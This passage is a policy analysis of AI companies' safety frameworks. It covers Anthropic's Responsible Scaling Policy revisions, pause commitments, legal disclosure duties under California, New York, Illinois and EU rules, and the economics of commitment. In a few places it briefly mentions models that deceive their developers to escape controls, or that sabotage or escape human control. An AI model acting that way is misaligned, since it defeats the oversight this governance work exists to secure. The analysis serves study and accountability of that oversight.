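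In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic also wrote that it had hoped reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, which leaves the actual risk unclear, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk. A company that paused without compelling evidence might persuade nobody and appear to be raising a false alarm.

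The second lesson was that governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. The third was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that its highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND's judgment supports this lesson less than it seems to, because the security that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations is roughly SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky's estimate that security against state attackers would require a long pause is more relevant, though he led the rewrite.

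These reasons justify changing the thresholds, and perhaps allowing more exceptions. They do less to justify removing the default, because the old exception already covered a competitor that raced ahead without safeguards. GovAI considers keeping the promise and relying on the exception, but rejects this because Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The old policy also discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could trigger a pause.

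This seems right but incomplete. A company that can admit to a serious risk and still proceed has less reason to understate it. But outsiders wanted an honest assessment largely because a finding of serious risk was supposed to stop the company from proceeding.

Anthropic also said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but chose not to because this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That was the better choice, because a weak standard under the old name would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

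### Four more versions by July

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in the next five months, ending with version 3.4, which is still current.

| Version | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | A statement that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix does not require it | No clear loosening |
| 3.2, April 29 | LTBT power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; regular briefings for the trustees | None |
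| 3.3, May 26 | New-weapons threshold extended to attacks about as damaging as COVID-19, not only far worse ones | Same threshold limited to models that can replace world-leading specialists; narrower trigger for extra risk analyses |
| 3.4, July 8 | Disclosure of every redaction in a public Risk Report | Full reports for at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance; a higher bar for automated research |

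The trustees gained the most important new power. They can now request a review of any Risk Report and reject a reviewer they consider too friendly to the company. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult them when choosing outside reviewers, and it had to commission a review only for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. The trustees still cannot stop a launch over a reviewer's findings, and Anthropic does not have to publish the reviews they request.

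The change to staff access weakened a different check. Anthropic had presented its employees as a safeguard against misleading redactions, because they could read the full report and object if the public version hid something important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that some information is now too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. Everyone with regular clearance still receives a version with minimal redactions. Two hundred readers of the full report are enough to spot a problem, but the policy does not specify how Anthropic chooses them, and a group made up mostly of managers might be less willing to object.

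Anthropic also dropped a smaller protection without listing the change as a loosening. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each draft report, but Version 3.4 only requires the company to solicit internal feedback.

The threshold for automated research matters most because it determines which models are "highly capable", and therefore when the compulsory outside reviews and the duties to delay can apply. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), one way to meet it was for AI progress to reach double the rate expected without AI's help. Version 3.4 also requires progress to reach double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. If progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI, but AI tools restored the old speed, this could have met the threshold in April under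 Version 3.1 but not in July under Version 3.4. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration rather than AI offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, which is a sensible reason for the change. However, the new wording allows a company whose research depends heavily on AI to remain below the threshold.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which makes these later changes easier to follow than the February rewrite.

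### Had Anthropic led people to expect a binding pause?

Karnofsky defends the rewrite by arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He saw the original as a first version, and would have pushed for a much less ambitious one if he had thought people would treat later loosening as dishonourable. In his view, readers should judge each change on its merits, and it "should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons".

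He also concedes part of the critics' case, writing that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

Critics cite statements by Anthropic employees as evidence of how this impression arose. In 2023, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic plainly had not read the policy. Mowshowitz reproduces this exchange and an account from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their systems from state-backed hackers.

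Hubinger has since argued that he was describing the conditions for a pause, not promising that they would never change. His words in 2023 are consistent with this, but someone asking when a company will pause usually wants to know what it will do, and a full answer would have mentioned that the Board could change the conditions. Habryka's account of private conversations is harder to check, though Karnofsky's concession makes it more believable. Habryka also says that Karnofsky had consistently described the policy as a weaker commitment, so Anthropic's staff may have understood it in different ways.

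A reader who knew that Anthropic could amend its framework might have expected it to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned, but still have been surprised when it gave up pausing as the default response to missing safeguards. Habryka argues that Anthropic also benefited when people read the commitment as a promise, because this made working there more socially acceptable and helped the company deflect criticism.

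The two sides disagree less about what Anthropic should have done in 2026. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but concludes that the policy now contains "only statements of intent". GovAI's authors, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, reacted badly at first but came to think it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in the policy that it would not follow.

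Candour is better than a promise nobody intends to keep, but Anthropic could have committed to more and still been candid. GovAI suggests that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the Board to approve any model above a certain capability level. Neither commitment would have depended on what competitors did.

### What the rewrite cost Anthropic

The clearest harm was a loss of trust among people who follow AI safety closely. Mowshowitz argues that future coordination will be harder because people relied on the old promise, and that other developers now have an excuse to avoid demanding commitments. Anthropic faced no formal penalty under the policy because it had followed its own procedure. It uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements such as California's, so rewriting the RSP did not necessarily change its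 legal duties.

Anthropic lost some support among safety researchers later in the year, though it is hard to say how much the rewrite contributed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, where a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These complaints concerned the company's whole strategy, not just its February amendment.

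GovAI's fear that rivals would weaken their own frameworks is also hard to test. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework six months after Anthropic's, but OpenAI's concerns about Astra would be enough to explain that decision.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares after the company gave up its promise to pause. Nolan calls the stock market launch, nine months later, a "blockbuster".

### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

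On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for that launch that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable, which would matter for outside review. The duties to delay can also apply to a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if Anthropic's competitors fit one of the first two rows of the table.

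The announcement partly supports the argument that milder consequences make a company more honest. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast. It would have had good reason to avoid declaring this if doing so could have triggered a long pause. But it also had to avoid misleading investors, so the new policy may not be the only reason it made the declaration.

Dario Amodei announced a six-week delay on November 30. Eadicicco describes it as a pause in general release, but it may be broader, because Nolan writes that Anthropic pushed back the next model's training. The company is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, or how well its models follow human intentions and values. It is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

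Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence that a short delay need not frighten investors, and even weaker evidence of how they would react to the multi-year pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required.

The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic can still choose to pause without a binding promise. It does not fully rebut Mowshowitz, who had promised to admit being wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may be too short to count, and Anthropic itself chose when to stop and for how long. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That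 condition is much harder to meet than the old one, which required only that safeguards be missing.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei proposes that a future law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

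Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. The waits would then total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

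Anthropic calls the 14-day waiting period an experiment and hopes to formalise its new steps over time. Version 3.4 of the RSP does not include the waiting period, so the company could drop it without the Board vote needed to amend the RSP.

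## What must be disclosed when a framework is waived or changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires the company to report departures from the safeguards it says it has. If Anthropic dropped its new 14-day waiting period, the policy would require it to tell the public only if it had already described the wait as a safeguard in a Risk Report. US state laws require companies to publish amendments to their frameworks but, with one exception, do not require them to announce that they have broken their own rules.

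### What Anthropic promises to report

When a Risk Report describes a safeguard that is in place or about to be, Anthropic promises either to keep to the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", including temporary ones. It will generally report them in a later Risk Report, which must also explain how they affected the overall risk. Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk, but the policy sets no such limit on temporary deviations.

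This sensibly lets staff replace a filter without first asking the Board when attackers have learned to get around it. It also lets Anthropic suspend a safeguard without breaking this rule, provided it reports the suspension afterwards.

Anthropic could report a deviation months after it happens, because it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and each covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report published on July 1 describes the safeguards as of June 1, and Anthropic suspends one of them on June 2. It may mention the suspension in the July report but doesn't have to. The next report might not appear until January 1, seven months after the suspension. Anthropic also decides which deviations are noteworthy.

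Anthropic has a separate process for breaches of the policy. Staff can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they wish, and Anthropic must investigate and record its findings. The Board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. If a breach is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the Board and "may provide public notice", so telling the public is optional even for the most serious breaches. The policy also does not expressly require Anthropic to tell the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), although the trustees receive regular briefings on related subjects.

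Some breaches would become public anyway. If an employee switched off a filter without permission, the next Risk Report should mention it as a deviation. But if the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a Risk Report without asking colleagues for the feedback that the policy requires, there would be no deviation to report, because no model's safeguards would have changed. Outside reviewers might find the omission in their yearly review of Anthropic's procedures, but Anthropic does not promise to publish that review.

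Anthropic has good reasons not to announce every breach immediately. An announcement could expose a weakness to attackers before engineers have fixed it, or reveal which employee complained. These reasons justify delaying a notice or leaving out details, but not permanently withholding news of a serious breach that the company has already fixed.

In March 2026, Anthropic posted an updated policy on reporting breaches, which gave staff more ways to report and let them ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally could be useful because an employee who is unsure how to read a rule may not want to accuse a colleague of breaking it.

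### The lapses Anthropic disclosed in 2024

In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic disclosed four lapses. It had finished some evaluations three days late, replaced an autonomy test without amending the policy, and been unable to establish a safety buffer. The fourth lapse, probably the most important, was that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's full ability.

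Anthropic gave the examples of best-of-N, where testers let the model try a task several times and count its best attempt, and chain-of-thought prompting, where they have it work through the problem before answering. Testing without these techniques can make a model look much weaker than it would be for a determined user. If a model solves a problem on 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will solve it at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. A company that tested the model only once per problem might conclude that the model was safely below a threshold it had already reached.

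Anthropic said its internal report had disclosed the missing techniques, that it thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely, and that it had begun to track such gaps systematically. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. This may well be right for the models of 2024, but only Anthropic made that assessment. Outsiders could not check it from the list, which does not name the affected models or the evaluations that lacked the techniques.

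The list appeared on the same day as version 2.0 of the policy, which relaxed the rules on evaluation dates, autonomy tests and the safety buffer. The missing techniques were the only problem that Anthropic addressed entirely by changing its own practice. It concluded from the year that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses beside the new rules, which let readers see which failures had led to looser requirements. But a company that waits to disclose a lapse until it has rewritten the rule can more easily present the lapse as a fault in the rule. If Anthropic had published the lapses a few months earlier, readers could have asked whether it should simply have complied with the old rules.

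### What the laws require

California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

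New York's RAISE Act follows California's wording closely. The governor signed the final version on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed on July 6, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), but its duty to have a framework and comply with it does not begin until 2028.

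Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice commit to creating, implementing and updating a framework. They must send each update within five business days to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, with a log of how and why the framework changed.

| Law or code | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
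| California SB 53 | Material modification | 30 days | New framework and justification | Public | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Material modification | 30 days | New framework and justification | Public; the regulator may also require a copy | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, framework duty from 2028 | Material modification | 30 days | New framework and justification | Public | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
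| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audit | 30 days after the company receives the report | Material deviations and the reasons for them | Public, emergency management agency and attorney general, with redactions | Same as above |
| EU Code of Practice | Update to the framework | Five business days | Updated framework and change log | AI Office | None under the Code itself; AI Act fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

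The New York penalties come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois penalties are in the engrossed bill, an earlier print of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

None of these provisions requires the company to announce an amendment beforehand or get an official's approval. The AI Office learns of an amendment sooner than the American public does, though privately, and can do more with the information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from August 2, 2026 the Commission can enforce the AI Act by requesting information, obtaining access to models or recalling them.

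Illinois's law is the only one of the three state laws that requires a company to disclose that it departed from its framework. California's closest requirement applies to new models. A large developer must publish, before or at launch, summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, so a company that skipped a required safeguard could not claim to have installed it. The company might try to list only the steps it did take, and a court would then have to decide whether the list was misleading.

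SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Such an incident requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an executive decided to launch a model without a required safeguard, the developer would not have to report that decision under this duty unless one of these things followed.

### Why a company may prefer to amend first

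The law can treat an override and an amendment very differently. Suppose SB 53 covers the invented company. If the company launches on June 22 while its framework still forbids the launch, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If its board instead lowers the security standard on June 15, the June 22 launch complies with the new version. The company then has until July 15, more than three weeks after the launch, to publish the new text and its reasons.

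SB 53 does not settle whether the amendment would protect the company before publication. The law requires a developer to comply with a framework and to publish it, so the attorney general could argue that the old version binds the company until the new one is online. The company would answer that allowing 30 days for publication implies that the modified framework can be in use in the meantime. The company's reading seems more natural.

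None of the state laws sets a standard for the justification a developer gives when it changes its framework, and no official has to approve that justification. But a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a developer lowered a standard to meet a launch date and then wrote that new research had made the old standard unnecessary, the attorney general could challenge that explanation. Admitting that the developer could not meet the old standard in time would satisfy the duty to give a justification.

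A company's board could not delete the security rules from its framework, because all three state laws list ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the protection of unreleased model weights. The laws require the company to describe its approach to each subject but do not set a minimum level of protection. New York requires the description to be "in detail", which may rule out the vaguest wording but not a weak standard.

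Smaller amendments may go undisclosed, because the notice rule applies only to material modifications and the company makes the first judgment about what is material. In May 2025, Anthropic changed which insiders its security standard covers and published the change, although it described it as a minor revision. Another company could decide that a change to a footnote did not require notice.

A company that lowers a safeguard under the conditions in its framework's exception clause has complied with the framework and has not modified it, so it has no violation to defend and no amendment to publish. What the public learns depends largely on the clause and on what the company says in its report on the model.

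There is a reasonable case for treating amendments more leniently than breaches. A company should be able to correct a bad test without waiting for a regulator, and if it needed permission for every change, it might put as little as possible in its framework. California's legislature also said it wanted more transparency, and a published amendment gives the public something to criticise. The case for leniency would be stronger if the public saw the amendment before the company relied on it.

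A company saves little in fines by amending its safety framework instead of breaking it. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law covers, and far less for the largest developers. Late amendments to the bill reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine, and it can avoid that finding by amending the rules first.

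### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect. The dispute was over whether a High rating in cybersecurity also required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. OpenAI read the Preparedness Framework as requiring them only under narrower conditions, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

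OpenAI had explained its reading when it released the model, which would help it against a charge of misleading the public. SB 53 excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no similar excuse for failing to comply with a framework. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, and if the Preparedness Framework was the document that the law required OpenAI to follow, then OpenAI could have violated SB 53 while sincerely believing that it had complied. Its sincerity might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

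The law does not explain how to interpret an ambiguous framework. A court could favour the company's reading because the company wrote the document and knows what it meant. Or it could favour the stricter reading, because otherwise a company could protect itself by writing unclearly. This would give companies a reason to clarify their rules before a launch, but it would sometimes penalise them for honest drafting mistakes.

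Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could not use such a suit to have a court choose between these readings. SB 53 does not require the attorney general to answer a watchdog's complaint or explain a decision not to sue. A dispute like this can therefore stay open indefinitely while the company keeps selling the model and applies its own interpretation to the next one.

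OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, does not mention the dispute, but it changes the document that a similar complaint would have to rely on.

### Separate documents for legal compliance

OpenAI now identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law. The company says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The newer Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties.

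The legal document omits some of the firmest rules in the Preparedness Framework. Its two upper tiers for biological risk closely match the framework's High and Critical thresholds, but it commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safeguards without tying particular ones to each tier. It does not include the explicit rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. It also leaves out the exception for a rival's dangerous model and OpenAI's promise to publicly acknowledge using that exception.

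The legal document covers loss of control, the risk closest to the subject of the Midas Project's complaint, but calls most of its tiers for that risk "exploratory". A watchdog relying on this document alone would struggle to identify a particular safeguard that OpenAI had failed to install. It would have to argue that OpenAI had misjudged the remaining risk, which is much harder to prove from outside.

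Anthropic also separates its voluntary commitments from its legal ones. It calls the RSP voluntary and says it will use separate documents where legal requirements "exceed or differ from" the policy. The RSP concentrates on the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53 covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, so Anthropic needs a legal document that covers smaller disasters than the RSP was written to prevent.

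If a company could be fined for missing any goal it published, it would probably publish fewer ambitious goals. Keeping two documents also lets it put experiments and targets that might fail in a voluntary framework, and limit the legal one to what it is confident it can do every time. But a company can then put its most demanding promises in the document that the law is less likely to enforce. Readers who have heard only of the voluntary framework may also assume that a law requiring companies to follow their safety frameworks covers it.

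Companies may not be entirely free to choose which document the law covers. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework and the RSP both seem to fit that definition. The attorney general could plausibly argue that a developer must comply with every document that meets it, whatever the company calls the document. The company would reply that it has published one framework for this purpose and that the law requires only "a" framework, and the singular wording supports that reply.

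The ban on misleading statements is broader, covering anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in either document or in a blog post. Even if a court decided that California's duty to comply covered only the legal document, OpenAI could not safely claim to have followed the Preparedness Framework if it knew that it had not, and would be safer saying nothing.

European law adds a document that the public may not see in full, OpenAI's Safety & Security Framework under the EU's Code. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of that document, so a change to the full text might not appear in the summary. OpenAI promises to review its adherence to the Code at least once a year and to draft a remediation plan if it finds a failure. It does not promise to publish the plan, although the Commission could ask for information about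 it.

### How a hidden departure could come to light

An employee may be the first person able to report that an executive has set a rule aside. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, including a failure by their company to follow its framework. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report at least monthly. They must share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report.

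These protections help officials more than the public. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and its specific protections do not mention journalists. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports, but only with the information anonymised and combined. An employee who objects to an amendment is in a weaker position, because amendments are usually lawful. The employee would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger.

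The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements for frameworks and explain the reasons for it. Those requirements include complying with the developer's own framework, so the audit report should disclose a launch without a safeguard that the framework requires.

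The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If the company broke a rule just after one audit, the public might wait more than a year to learn about it, and the redactions could remove useful details. But the company could no longer decide whether the breach deserved a public notice. If the company amended the rule before a launch, an audit would reveal less, because the auditor would normally check the launch against the new rule.

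New York could require earlier disclosure without passing another law. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting or publication rules to support safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to make developers report each override or waiver, with reasons, within the same 30 days they have for amendments. US securities rules already require public companies to disclose some waivers of their ethics codes. The office might also ask for notice of an amendment before a launch that depends on it, but that would be harder to justify because the legislature already lets developers publish amendments up to 30 days after making them.

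## Why a promised pause becomes harder to keep near the threshold

Disclosure makes it more embarrassing for a company to abandon a promised pause, but the company's reasons for abandoning it also get stronger as its models improve. The company makes the promise years ahead, when a pause is a remote possibility, and has to keep it when a finished model is waiting for release. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best for its maker when announced is no longer best when it has to be carried out. This can happen even if executives were sincere when they made the promise and nothing unexpected has happened since.

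### Plans that fail without any surprise

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person planning how to spread a fixed amount of spending over the coming years. The person faces no uncertainty and can reconsider at any time. Strotz showed that the person will usually abandon the plan even if everything happens as expected.

This happens because people give extra weight to whatever is close. Suppose someone gives this year's pleasures a weight of 1, next year's 0.5 and the following year's 0.45. In 1956, the person values 1957 and 1958 almost equally, so they plan to spend about the same in each. When 1957 arrives, it has a weight of 1 and 1958 has only 0.5, so the person spends more in 1957 than planned. Only someone whose weights shrink by the same proportion every year avoids this.

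Strotz described two ways to respond when people expect to abandon their own plans. One is precommitment, in which they remove some of their future options or arrange a penalty for breaking the plan. Strotz did this by taking his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, which cost him some interest. The other is to choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, as Anthropic says it did in 2026. Strotz found many examples of precommitment. He thought it was not more common because people do not know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, and will give something up to keep their options open. AI developers have at least as much reason to keep their options open.

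*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this problem affects even a patient government with fixed aims, because other people act on what they expect the government to do. For example, a government that doesn't want houses built on a flood plain announces that it won't build dams to protect them. But people know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the government's best option, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Kydland and Prescott stressed that this can happen without policymakers being "stupid or evil".

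A company's promise to pause might persuade a researcher to join and a legislator to put off a stricter law. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the researcher has done two years' work and the legislative session is over. The company keeps the benefit of that work and the delay whether or not it pauses.

### Telling inconsistency from learning

A company may drop a promise because it has learned something new. One way to tell is to imagine describing the present situation to its executives on the day they made the promise. If they would have said the promise wasn't meant for such a case, they have changed their minds on new evidence. If they would have said it was meant for exactly this case, the problem is time inconsistency.

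If a laboratory trial finds that novices do no better with a model than with a textbook, the company has learned that the model's safeguards are unnecessary and has a reason to drop them. It has no such reason to abandon a promised pause when it finds that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are late and a pause would be expensive, because it planned for that situation when it made the promise.

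Real decisions often mix the two. When Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite, it said it had recognised from the start that it would probably struggle to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. That difficulty was therefore not new evidence, although the slow response of governments came closer to being so.

### A promise worth making and worth breaking

A numerical example shows how a sensible promise can fail. Suppose a company gains 5 now, in recruits, goodwill and lighter regulation, by promising to pause. It would lose 8 if it had to pause, and there is a 40% chance that its framework will require it to. The expected loss is 40% of 8, or 3.2, so the promise looks worth making, with an expected net gain of 1.8.

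Then a model reaches the threshold. The company has already received the 5, so only the remaining losses matter. It would lose 8 by pausing but only 3, through criticism and resignations, by breaking the promise, so it breaks the promise. This is consistent with the original forecast, which included a 40% chance of reaching this point.

Observers can do the same calculation in advance. If they are sure that the company will break its promise, they will give it nothing for making one. The company is then worse off for being free to break its promise, because it misses the gain of 1.8 that it could have had if it were able to bind itself.

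The effect on honest companies may be worse. Suppose some companies would keep the promise no matter what, and observers think there is a 30% chance that a given company is one of them. They might then value its promise at 30% of 5, or 1.5. An honest company expects to lose 3.2 by keeping the promise, which is more than 1.5, so it has a reason not to promise. A company that intends to break its promise expects to lose only 40% of 3, or 1.2, so it would still gain by promising. If observers discount every promise equally, promises could therefore come mainly from the companies least likely to keep them.

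### What makes a promise believable

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argued that people can gain from giving up some of their freedom. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if they pay more. A seller who sees the bet knows that the buyer would now lose money by going above $16,000.

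The company in the numerical example could similarly arrange to forfeit something worth 6 if it broke its promise. It would then lose 9 by breaking the promise, up from 3, which is more than the 8 it would lose by pausing. But Schelling noticed that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the house buyer from the bet. The bet works best if the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons never to renegotiate. A company that can amend its own framework can release itself from its promise without anyone else's agreement.

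Companies can also stake their reputations on keeping a promise, but Schelling pointed out that this requires an audience that can see both the promise and the outcome. Safety frameworks are public, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold or whether its safeguards are adequate.

Schelling advised anyone making a threat to word it so that it leaves as little room for judgment as possible, because once the threat has failed to deter, neither side wants it carried out. Likewise, by the time a promised pause is due, the company, its investors and many of its customers would often prefer to find a reason to continue.

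The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 left companies much discretion over whether to pause. None scored above 50% on whether the company would halt development until its safeguards were sufficient, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". An outsider could not identify from this wording any event that would oblige xAI to stop.

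Schelling also suggested dividing a large promise into small ones, so that each side can test the other with little at stake. A pause of unknown length at a single threshold doesn't allow this, because nobody learns whether the company will keep its word until it has the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic's new 14-day wait after training a frontier model is closer to what Schelling had in mind. If Anthropic published the dates, outsiders could check its record after two or three models. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence that it would accept a year-long pause, though, because it would lose so much more by waiting that long.

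### Putting a price on the exception

An unbreakable promise can be dangerous because its maker cannot foresee every emergency. In 1992, the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. A government appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker. Using that power would harm the government, which deters it from interfering in normal times. In an extreme shock the government would accept the harm, and the banker, knowing this, gives way.

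The same idea can apply to a pause. Suppose a company loses 4 by pausing in an ordinary case and 12 by pausing in an emergency, such as when it needs its new model to find software flaws that a hostile state is already using to attack hospitals. The company can override its promise to pause, but it takes a loss if it does.

| Price of an override | Ordinary case, where a pause costs 4 | Emergency, where a pause costs 12 |
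|---|---|---|
| 3 | Company overrides | Company overrides |
| 8 | Company pauses | Company overrides |
| 15 | Company pauses | Company pauses |

A price of 3 is too low to make the company keep its promise, while a price of 15 is high enough to rule out exceptions even in an emergency. Any price between 4 and 12 would allow exceptions only in emergencies, so it does not need to be set exactly. No one has to define an emergency in advance, because the company shows by paying that the exception is worth the price to it.

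However, whether a company pays the price depends on what a pause costs the company, which may differ from what it costs the public. A company about to lose its largest customer could also face a cost of 12, and it would pay the price of 8 and launch. A price therefore works better alongside a rule about which reasons count than in place of one. The price may also need to rise over time, because if competition pushed the cost of an ordinary pause from 4 to 9, a price of 8 would no longer hold the company to its promise.

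In Lohmann's model, the government never dismisses the banker, because the banker gives way first. Similarly, a head of safety at an AI company who expects the chief executive to override an objection might withdraw it, or ask for a weaker safeguard that the chief executive will accept. The company could then truthfully report that it had never overruled its safety staff. Readers couldn't tell from that report alone whether the staff had always prevailed or had learned not to raise objections they expected to lose.

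Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter*, argued that the penalty for breaking a commitment depends on an audience that notices the breach and can punish the government. Voters can remove a government, but they rarely follow the details well enough to excuse a justified exception. Experts can tell a good excuse from a bad one, but they are few and have less power. Germany's central bank regularly missed its money supply target and explained why to an expert audience, and its reputation did not suffer.

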